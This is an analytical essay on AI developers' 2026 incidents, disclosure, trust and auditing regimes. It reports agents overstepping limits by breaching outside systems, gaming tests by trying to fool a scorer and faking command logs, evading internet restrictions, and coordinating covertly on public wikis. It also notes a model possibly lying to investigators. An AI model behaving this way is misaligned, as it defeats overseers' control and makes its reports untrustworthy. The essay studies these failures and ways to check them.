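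Outsiders found the next incident. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd searched the web for signs of stray AI agents. They found that agents had made over 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers, from May onwards, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. The agents had used the site as a message board to share ways to complete tests and get round OpenAI's restrictions. Around half of their usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, explained that the agents were doing a web research task and had some access to the web, so they could reach the site without breaking out of anything.

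### How soon the company told people

OpenAI took one day to admit its part in the Hugging Face break-in. It was much slower about incidents that outsiders hadn't noticed.

Reuters reported the wiki takeover on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day. OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face, according to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*. The researchers who found the takeover suspect that OpenAI knew as early as June. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026) explains that internet addresses associated with OpenAI visited the site that month, and the agents' posts then fell off sharply. This suggests but doesn't prove that OpenAI's leaders knew, since an employee could have visited the site without telling anyone in charge.

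OpenAI's statement didn't say what the company had known or when, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* reported a claim that staff who wanted to investigate met resistance, including from the company's legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, but its reply didn't address whether executives wanted the matter kept from the public.

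OpenAI said in its defence that the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so wouldn't have belonged in its report on that incident, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Both points are fair, and no US law required OpenAI to disclose the takeover. But after the Hugging Face incident, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to ask whether OpenAI knew of similar cases, and Ryan said it refused to answer.

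Silence in reply to a direct question is more informative than ordinary silence. Suppose companies hiding another incident refuse to answer 90% of the time, and companies with nothing to hide refuse 40% of the time because their lawyers are cautious. A refusal should then raise someone's confidence that a company is hiding another incident from 50% to 69%. The European Commission has received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI, but won't say when it arrived. EU law gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, so the date would help to show whether OpenAI was slow to tell everyone or only the public.

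OpenAI was also slow to tell Australia about breaches by its models. In June the models gained access to a non-public part of a Medicare statistics service and retrieved internal files and credentials, though OpenAI has found no evidence that these included anyone's medical records. The company discovered the access in mid-August and told the Australian authorities in September, through a general email address, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public later that month. Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the government learned of the breaches almost three months after they happened.

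OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, calling it "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world." By then the company had found the Australian breaches and, if Reuters is right, the wiki takeover. Customers comparing models that week would have wanted to know about both incidents, though neither delay in disclosing them proves that OpenAI was protecting the launch.

OpenAI published a detailed account of one incident within about a week, though no outsider is known to have noticed it. On 20 September, a model in training had got round the company's internet restrictions and put questions to another company's chatbot. OpenAI had promised after the wiki story to improve its disclosure, and this account is the first good evidence that it meant to. However, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would be as open as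 it could, but that weaknesses its agents find in other companies' systems would be "their call to disclose or not". Those companies can't be relied on to publicize their own security failures.

### Whether the first account held

Anthropic's first account of the break-ins by its models needed three corrections. On 30 July the company reported three incidents, the earliest in April. It considered them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because it had told the models they had no internet access when a misconfiguration had given it to them. It was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model stopped attacking once it identified the target as real.

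In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which it found in records its first search had missed. It no longer thought the models had made an innocent mistake. Their written reasoning had described the internet as a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was real, and Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed." When researchers re-ran the most worrying model with clearer evidence that its targets were real, it mostly continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When they re-ran the newest model from points in its own record, it usually continued the attack too, so its good behaviour in July may have been luck.

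All three original errors made Anthropic look better, by making the incidents seem fewer, less worrying and less likely to happen again. A search that misses incidents can only undercount them, so the number was always likely to rise. The other two errors could have made the incidents look either better or worse, but a company that investigates itself tends to stop looking when it reaches a comfortable answer. Readers of any developer's first account should therefore expect the truth to be somewhat worse than reported, even if the developer is honest.

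Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the corrections, most of which nobody outside the company could have made. But it found the missed records while gathering material for METR, an independent research organisation that had agreed to investigate. Without that arrangement, the fourth incident might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident has held up on the dates, but outsiders added to its explanation. OpenAI emphasised that the models were looking online for solutions to the tests, though it also described some attempts to tamper with records. At OpenAI's request, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research studied one week of the incident. They concluded that the agents could already produce answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue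 AI attack on Hugging Face*). That motive is more worrying because a model that tries to hide its cheating is harder to catch.

### Whether it happened again

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). About a month later, on 20 September, a model got out again. The harm was trivial compared with July. The agent asked a chatbot for the capital of France to check that the connection worked, then sent 18 more questions about its task.

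OpenAI had argued that its training was safe because the model couldn't reach the live internet and monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet. Monitoring partly worked, since a human reviewer acknowledged an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have. Staff weren't sure whether to stop it, and did so by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). In July, OpenAI had taken twelve days after the escape to discover what its models had done. It was still failing to contain its models, but it had become much faster at noticing.

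The company's response had changed even more. On 5 July it had found that agents controlled one of its internal services, and it resumed the hacking tests within two days. In September, over a far smaller incident, it abandoned the model involved and paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A careless company would probably have fixed the gap and carried on, as OpenAI had done in July. If 60% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones would have paused, the pause raises someone's confidence that the company is now careful from 50% to 75%. But lawmakers and journalists were watching closely by September, and a careless company under that pressure might pause too.

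When OpenAI resumed training, it cut off its most capable models from the live internet. Since July it had kept a few connections for purposes such as logging and checking identities, but its own testing agents found weaknesses in almost all of them, Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the testers also found ways for agents to escape their isolated machines and pass messages to each other. OpenAI says it has fixed these problems.

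The number of weaknesses OpenAI found shows that its repairs after July were inadequate. Its decision to search for them and publish the result is good evidence of honesty, and some evidence that it has become more competent. It plans to keep models offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access," but it hasn't said what would count as better. Outsiders will be able to check whether the ban ends, but not whether OpenAI was right to end it.

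### Competence, honesty and goodwill

The incidents don't all point the same way, and a single rating for each company would hide that.

| Incident | Competence | Honesty | Goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Poor, with warnings missed from May | Fairly good, though the victim was close behind | Mixed, since OpenAI told the victim at once but had let tests continue |
| Anthropic's four break-ins | Poor, with one unnoticed for about seven months | Good, since it disclosed what nobody else knew and corrected itself | Fairly good, since it stopped its hacking tests the day it saw signs of trouble |
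| German wiki | Poor | Poor, with weeks of silence and a refusal to answer lawmakers | Unclear until OpenAI says when it knew |
| Australian websites | Poor | Mixed, since OpenAI reported the breaches but late | Poor, since it let a government wait for weeks |
| 20 September | Mixed, since the alert worked but the automatic stop failed | Good | Good, since it paused over a small harm |

Goodwill is the hardest column to fill in, because a company that doesn't care and one that is badly organised can behave in the same way. Checking whether the company gained from its mistake can help tell them apart. OpenAI gained nothing by sending its warning to a general inbox instead of phoning somebody, and it could have sent nothing if it had wanted to hide the breach. So the choice of address looks like carelessness. The weeks of silence before the warning did benefit OpenAI, so they count more against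 its goodwill.

Hindsight also distorts comparisons between companies. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, the first day of its search, while OpenAI's staff let a test continue on 27 June. But Anthropic's staff had just read about Hugging Face, an example OpenAI's staff didn't have. It would be fairer to compare how each company responds to its next early warning.

### Why counting reports misleads

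Comparing developers by their number of reported incidents can reward the worst of them. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents in a year and reports 90% of them, while another has 30 and reports 10%. The public hears of 9 incidents at the first company and 3 at the second, so the second looks three times as safe even though it had three times as many incidents.

Even a well-meaning company can report only what it has looked for, so a developer that doesn't search will have nothing to report. Searching is expensive. OpenAI put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at over $500,000 a day, according to an earlier post linked in *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), from the incident-tracking blog Bot Mutiny. When Anthropic disclosed its break-ins, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, said he suspected that other top AI companies had incidents they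 had missed or kept quiet, according to ARY News' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests* (2026).

The incident count also depends on who is counting. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents and uses AI to write the entries. It lists the wiki takeover twice. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates it from May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts it in spring 2024, but it happened in 2026. A researcher who counted entries by year would wrongly record one such incident for OpenAI in 2023 and another in 2024.

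Dividing incidents by the amount of testing seems fairer than counting them, but companies can choose what to divide by. In July, Anthropic had found six runs with a break-in among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. After the fourth incident, it had found seven such runs in a search of roughly 481 million records, or about 1 in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, though the models' behaviour was the same. Most of the added records came from other kinds of work, including many in which a model had little chance to attack anyone.

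It is better to compare how companies search for incidents. At the Australian hearing in October, Anthropic said that a review of its records had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. That statement deserves some trust because Anthropic had searched widely and had already published worse findings about itself. It would deserve much less from a developer that had never described a search.

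### Estimating what nobody has reported

Biologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake without catching them all, and the same method works for incidents if two groups search independently. Suppose one search finds 12 incidents and another finds 5, with 3 of them on both lists. The second search found 3 of the 12 incidents on the first list, or a quarter. If it found a quarter of all incidents, and it found 5, there must be about 20. In symbols, if the searches find a and b incidents and share m, the estimated total is

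N = a × b / m = 12 × 5 / 3 = 20.

The two searches found 12 + 5 − 3 = 14 different incidents between them, so about 6 remain unseen.

With so few shared incidents, the estimate is very rough. If 2 had been on both lists, the estimated total would be 30, with 15 unseen, and if 4 had been, it would be 15, with 2 unseen. If none had been, the formula would give no answer, though the lack of overlap would suggest that many incidents remained hidden.

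In September 2026, two groups were hunting for the same agents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, described new finds by Nightingale's researchers and others, including a high school chemistry wiki. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that a volunteer group called Swarmchasers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, though much of that lacked independent confirmation. The formula wouldn't give a reliable estimate from these numbers, because the two searches weren't independent. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, one of the volunteers, had given the first researchers' data to an AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases. Sharing clues leads both groups to the same sites, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. But he was also looking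 for sites that weren't in the first report, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. Nobody knows which effect is larger. It also isn't clear whether one swarm of agents on 14 websites should count as one incident or 14.

Anthropic's two searches for incidents are easier to compare. The first found 3 and the wider second one found 4, including those 3, so the formula estimates a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, with none unseen. But the company ran both searches, used Claude to review records in the second, and already knew what kind of incident to look for. Both searches could have missed an unfamiliar kind. They also covered only Anthropic's own records, and its assessment left out an incident that Britain's AI Security Institute had reported from its own tests of a Claude model.

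The method also assumes that every incident is equally easy to find. In the Hugging Face incident, agents spent much of their effort changing the logs of their own actions. The most worrying incidents are those in which a model succeeds at this. Two searches that both depend on the logs will miss the same incidents, so the estimate is best read as a minimum.

### Losing and regaining trust

People don't revise their trust by Bayes' rule. Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He and his colleagues gave 103 college students 45 imaginary news items about a large nuclear power plant in their community. The students said whether each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and rated the size of the effect from 1 to 7. Bad news had much larger effects than good news. Half of the students gave a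 6 or 7 to a report that people living near the plant were less healthy than average, but only 18% did so for a report that they were healthier.

Slovic's finding may partly reflect bias, but sound reasoning would produce much the same pattern. Suppose a careful operator has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, and a careless one has a 10% chance. An accident is then a tenth as likely with the careful operator as with the careless one. Both usually have quiet years, so a quiet year is only 1.1 times as likely (0.99/0.90) with the careful operator, and it would take about 24 of them to offset one accident. The health reports fit this explanation too. A badly run plant could make its neighbours ill, but a well-run one can't make them healthier than average, so good health is weaker evidence about its managers.

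In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon presented 396 people in Britain with good and bad news about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect on average, but people's existing attitudes to the food strongly influenced their reactions. If people react to AI companies in the same way, those who already distrusted OpenAI would have treated the Hugging Face incident as confirmation, which may be one reason the polls moved so little after July. Both studies asked people to predict their own reactions to invented news, and their reactions to real news may differ.

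How a company responds also matters. Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and colleagues compared apology with denial in two experiments in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004). Participants watched a recorded job interview with an accountant who was accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client at her previous firm. In some versions she was accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence. In others she was accused of doing it on purpose to please an important client, a failure of integrity. She then either apologised or denied responsibility. Apologising restored more trust when the accusation concerned competence, and denying restored more when it concerned integrity.

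A common explanation is that people expect even skilled workers to make mistakes, so an apology with a promise to improve reassures them. But they think only a dishonest person would deceive on purpose, so admitting to deception does lasting damage. In the second experiment, the participants also learned whether the accountant was guilty. A denial did better if she turned out to be innocent, but an apology did better if evidence of guilt emerged, so a false denial helps only if nobody discovers the truth.

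OpenAI's public responses match the pattern that worked best in those experiments. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee for what the models had done and said the company should have handled its response better. The company conceded that it had botched the matter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). In both statements the company admitted incompetence, but it flatly denied the more serious charge over the German wiki, that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. An honest company that had made mistakes and a dishonest company with good advisers would both respond this way, so neither the apology nor the denial should change anyone's estimate of OpenAI's honesty much. Evidence of what its executives knew about the wiki, and when, would matter far more.

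These results are limited because the participants were judging a stranger in a recording, with no past dealings and nothing at stake, and they answered straight away. *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) studied trust over several rounds of a game played for money. People could hand their money to a partner, who could share the increased sum or keep it all. Trust recovered when the partner kept the money early on and then behaved well, but if the partner had also lied about what they would do, it never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and a run of good behaviour.

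If that applies to companies, the wiki takeover may damage trust in OpenAI more in the long run than the break-in at Hugging Face, even though the break-in did far more harm. People can forgive a failure if the company admits it and then goes long enough without another. A proven cover-up would make them doubt the company's later reports too, including reports that nothing has gone wrong.

Only one of Slovic's 45 news items raised the students' trust substantially. It described a board of local citizens and environmentalists who would monitor the plant and have the legal authority to shut it down. Careful staff training and a year without reported safety problems had little effect.

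## Replacing trust with checks

The board in Slovic's news item could inspect the plant and close it, so the neighbours wouldn't have had to guess whether its managers were honest. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of colleagues, looked for ways to give outsiders a similar view of AI companies. It urged developers to make verifiable claims, meaning claims precise enough to turn out false and that outsiders can check against evidence. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to qualify, but "We tested this model for help with biological weapons before releasing it" could if somebody independent can see the test records. The report proposed ten ways to make claims easier to check, including outside audits, payments to people who find flaws, and records detailed enough to trace what a system did.

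An audit should raise confidence in a company's claim more when the auditor would catch more false claims. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company says it ran every safety test it promised, and that 95% of companies that ran the tests would say so, but so would 90% of those that didn't. Someone who was 50% confident that the company ran them should now be 51% confident. If an auditor who would catch four out of five false claims then examines the records and confirms this one, that person's confidence should rise to 84%. If the auditor would catch only one false claim in ten, it should rise to 54%.

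### How deep an audit goes

Brundage returned to the subject in January 2026 as lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, which has 47 co-authors. It proposes four levels of assurance, and at each higher level the auditor sees more and takes less on the company's word. The cost estimates are very rough guesses.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
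| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Use of several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Anything the company hides, and most of what it does with other models |
| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Partial access to models' inner workings, test logs, records of decisions, and interviews across the company | Problems in areas nobody sampled, secret training runs, skilled fraud |
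| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Full access to every model, staff messages about safety, and the right to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | All of this, plus surprise inspections, hardware checks and several independent teams | Tricks that nobody has thought of |

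Auditors at levels 1 and 2 assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Their audits can replace trust in the company's competence, because they can catch sloppy testing and selective reporting of favourable results, but they still depend on its honesty. Auditors can begin to check honesty at level 3, and at level 4 they assume that the company will cheat if it can. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 soon for the leaders. In January 2026 it estimated that level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began at once.

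The proposal also calls for auditors to examine the whole company, because a truthful report on one product can mislead people about everything else. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with some safeguards off. OpenAI later found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and tools. An auditor who tested only ChatGPT that June might well have passed it, perhaps correctly.

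Several co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for audits. But they propose rules that would restrict auditors, including public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before moving between an auditor and a developer, and an official body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Cost is a weak objection to the two lower levels, at least for the largest developers. OpenAI's estimate for reviewing its own agents was over $500,000 a day, so two days of that spending would pay for a level 2 audit at the low end of the range.

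### Who picks and pays the auditor

Even an auditor with full access may not report what they find if the company can replace them next year. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm they chose and paid. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's regulator over two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

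The researchers randomly chose half of 473 plants to follow new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate team repeated the measurements at some plants, also chosen at random, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings matched the team's. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors.

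Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a chimney, and their readings bunched just below the limit. The repeat measurements showed that 59% of plants exceeded it. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

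Under the old system, a pass was very weak evidence that a plant was obeying the law. Of every 100 plants, 59 were over the limit, but only 7 failed. Even if all 7 were over the limit, so were 52 of the 93 that passed, and a pass lowered the probability that a plant was breaking the law only from 59% to 56%. If the new rules cut false passes on particulates by the same 80%, a pass would have lowered that probability to about 20%.

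Some auditors worked under both systems, and the effect held when the researchers compared each auditor's reports under the two systems. So the new rules didn't work only by attracting more honest people. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central pool or the repeat measurements.

AI developers could copy most of this. If five of them each paid $2 million a year into a pool, it would fund about ten level 2 audits a year at the minimum cost, or two each. *Frontier AI Auditing* requires payment from someone other than the company only at level 3, though it urges exploring such arrangements sooner. Repeat measurements would be harder. A second team can rerun a hacking test on the same model, but no instrument measures whether managers listen to warnings. Few organisations have the skills to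 do these audits yet, so a random draw might send a cybersecurity firm to assess biological risks. A regulator could avoid that by drawing only from auditors with the right expertise.

### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI chose the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, much as Gujarat's plants had chosen their auditors. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. Their investigation compares poorly with METR's own view of what a full investigation needs, published just before it agreed terms with OpenAI in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises that view.

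| What METR had said a full investigation needs | What it got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 records, most of them missing a small part |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because how the behaviour arose was out of scope |
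| Weeks or months | Six days, over three visits |

OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, although the agents had started using improvised message boards in May and went on attacking OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI asked to add. The review did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could redact anything non-public. It limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, though the private version had over a hundred, and METR had to paraphrase others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, apart from cases the report points out.

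METR accepted no fee, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest in the Gujarat audits. It did use free credits for OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The need for future access was probably a larger pressure. METR wrote that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that while drafting it worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators again. It said this affected some judgement calls, though it stood by its conclusions. Admitting this makes an auditor more believable, but a legal right of access would remove the problem.

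The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though Sol had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and METR couldn't rule out that Sol had lied to them. Its analysis often took the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

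OpenAI deserves some credit for flexibility. The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited the team back twice after they raised problems with the data. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes the Redwood investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" on the last visit, when they had much fuller data. If the investigation had stopped after two days, the published account would have been substantially less accurate.

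### What the outsiders found

OpenAI's report treats the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the hacking test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) concluded instead that the agents already had a way to generate the answer to any task within four hours and wanted to fool the scorer. They thought the scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating, but OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check.

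Forlini also credits the outsiders, METR and Redwood, with establishing the scale of the attack and explaining the motive. About 1,200 agents sent each other over 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack. One agent handed out work to hundreds of others. Some agents ended their own runs, risking failure on their tasks, to set off tripwires that would give the rest information about the scorer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, points out that OpenAI's report quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning, which readers would need to judge the models' motives.

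The two reports also seem to disagree about the agents' attempts to fake records of their commands. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed affected what its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR found that about 7% of the records it examined contained false command output, which the agents had planted as small, obvious tests. Perhaps OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the one METR received, or OpenAI meant only that the false output didn't fool anyone. Without the outside report, readers wouldn't have known about this discrepancy.

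The most damaging facts about OpenAI, such as the warnings it received from May onwards, came from its own report, and METR had no mandate to check them. So the outsiders examined the models' behavior and mostly left out the company's. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a New York Times report of 29 September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. METR's agreement ruled out that kind of question.

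In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, investigates air crashes. It decides what to examine and can demand records. The manufacturer supplies experts to help collect facts, but doesn't take part in the analysis or edit the report.

METR's other work shows that outside access can produce findings even when it is voluntary. In May 2026 it published a study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let it examine their most capable internal models. According to The Decoder, the study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. No scandal had forced the four competitors to agree, and they might not agree again if the results start to hurt sales.

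### The White House Accord

On the day of the New York Times report, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. Trump had just ordered the government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company is to have four layers of control:

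- technical controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed

The accord has no penalties, and it doesn't settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that there is no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. In effect the accord recreates Gujarat's old system, but without a legal limit like the one its plants had to meet.

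The text is also hard to violate. A company could satisfy the third layer by hiring a friendly firm for two weeks, because the text sets no minimum for access or time. Under the method described earlier for checking promises, most of these commitments would be rated "not shown" for years.

Four layers of checks protect best when they fail for different reasons. If each layer independently misses a dangerous problem 30% of the time, all four miss it less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴ = 0.8%). But if there is also a 10% chance that managers keep the relevant facts from everyone who is supposed to check, all four layers fail about 11% of the time. Adding a fifth layer would then barely help, and an auditor with the right to get the facts directly would help far more.

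AI Central's blog post *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the accord asks only for what every signatory already does, and that it would burden smaller competitors if it became law. The first claim goes too far. At Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet, there was no sign of any special duty to report to directors on AI, so a board committee to oversee it would be a change. At Meta and SpaceX, though, the committee's members would owe their seats to the founder whose decisions they were checking. The burden on smaller competitors depends on who the law covers. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold in New York's law, a level 1 audit would cost about 0.1% of revenue. The cost would be a much larger share of a small start-up's revenue, but a small start-up is also less likely to build a frontier model.

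Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people, the Associated Press reported. Dario Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start". The accord may prove more useful later. Its text includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and all six companies declared that they were committed to audits whether or not a law required them, so they will find it harder to argue that an audit law is unreasonable.

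### What the law already requires

Some of these duties are already law, though the outside audits mostly are not. The table compares the main rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | In force | What developers must do | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | None required |
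| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties to California's and New York's | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Assess and reduce the largest risks, report serious incidents | Outside evaluators for most of the riskiest models, under the code |

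The law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Until 2028, then, a developer can obey every state law on the list without an independent audit. How useful the Illinois audits are will depend, as in Gujarat, on who assigns the auditor, who pays, and whether anyone repeats the work.

California's law requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks and bars them from making materially false statements about doing so. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This should make silent revision riskier, but the justification needn't list every change, and a company can still write a framework so vague that it can hardly break it.

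Incident-reporting laws leave gaps. Most of California's categories of critical safety incident require death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that exposed another company's data, as at Hugging Face, may therefore not qualify. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the EU's duty to report serious incidents may not cover the internal research model that OpenAI blamed. The EU's Act mainly concerns models put on the European market, and OpenAI never released this one. California does require large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

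The European code of practice is the broadest of the rules. Companies must show that they comply with the Act, either by signing the code or in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Developers have 2 to 15 days to report an incident, depending on the kind of harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* judges that the code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, while the California and New York laws cover the first two only partly. Neither state law covers harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

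Whistleblowers can do some of what auditors do, and they already know where the problems are. SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger if their job involves assessing or managing such risks, and large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. An engineer on another team who discovers a cover-up has to rely on general employment law.

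The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, didn't need a new AI law to begin an inquiry. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. AI Central says the FTC also planned to question METR. The agency doesn't depend on the companies for access. It can compel answers to questions that METR had agreed not to ask, and OpenAI can't redact the results before the agency reads them.

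The FTC also has limits as a check on AI companies. Its powers against deception apply to what companies tell consumers, so they do little to constrain a company that makes few promises. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the companies' safety campaign as a way to keep out competitors, according to AI Central. He may be right about some of them, but an agency that starts from that view may look harder for exaggerated warnings than for missing safeguards.

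### What it costs to skip a safeguard

A rule changes behaviour only if breaking it costs more than it saves. Let S be the amount a company saves by skipping a safeguard, p the chance that someone catches it, and F the fine. A company that cares only about money will skip the safeguard unless

pF > S, or F > S / p.

If skipping a safeguard saves $50 million and regulators catch 20% of companies that do it, the fine has to exceed $50 million / 0.2, or $250 million, to make skipping it unprofitable on average.

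California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so its maximum EU fine would be about $390 million.

| Rule | Largest fine | Expected fine at a 20% chance | Share of the $50 million saved |
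|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $0.2 million | 0.4% |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | $0.6 million | 1.2% |
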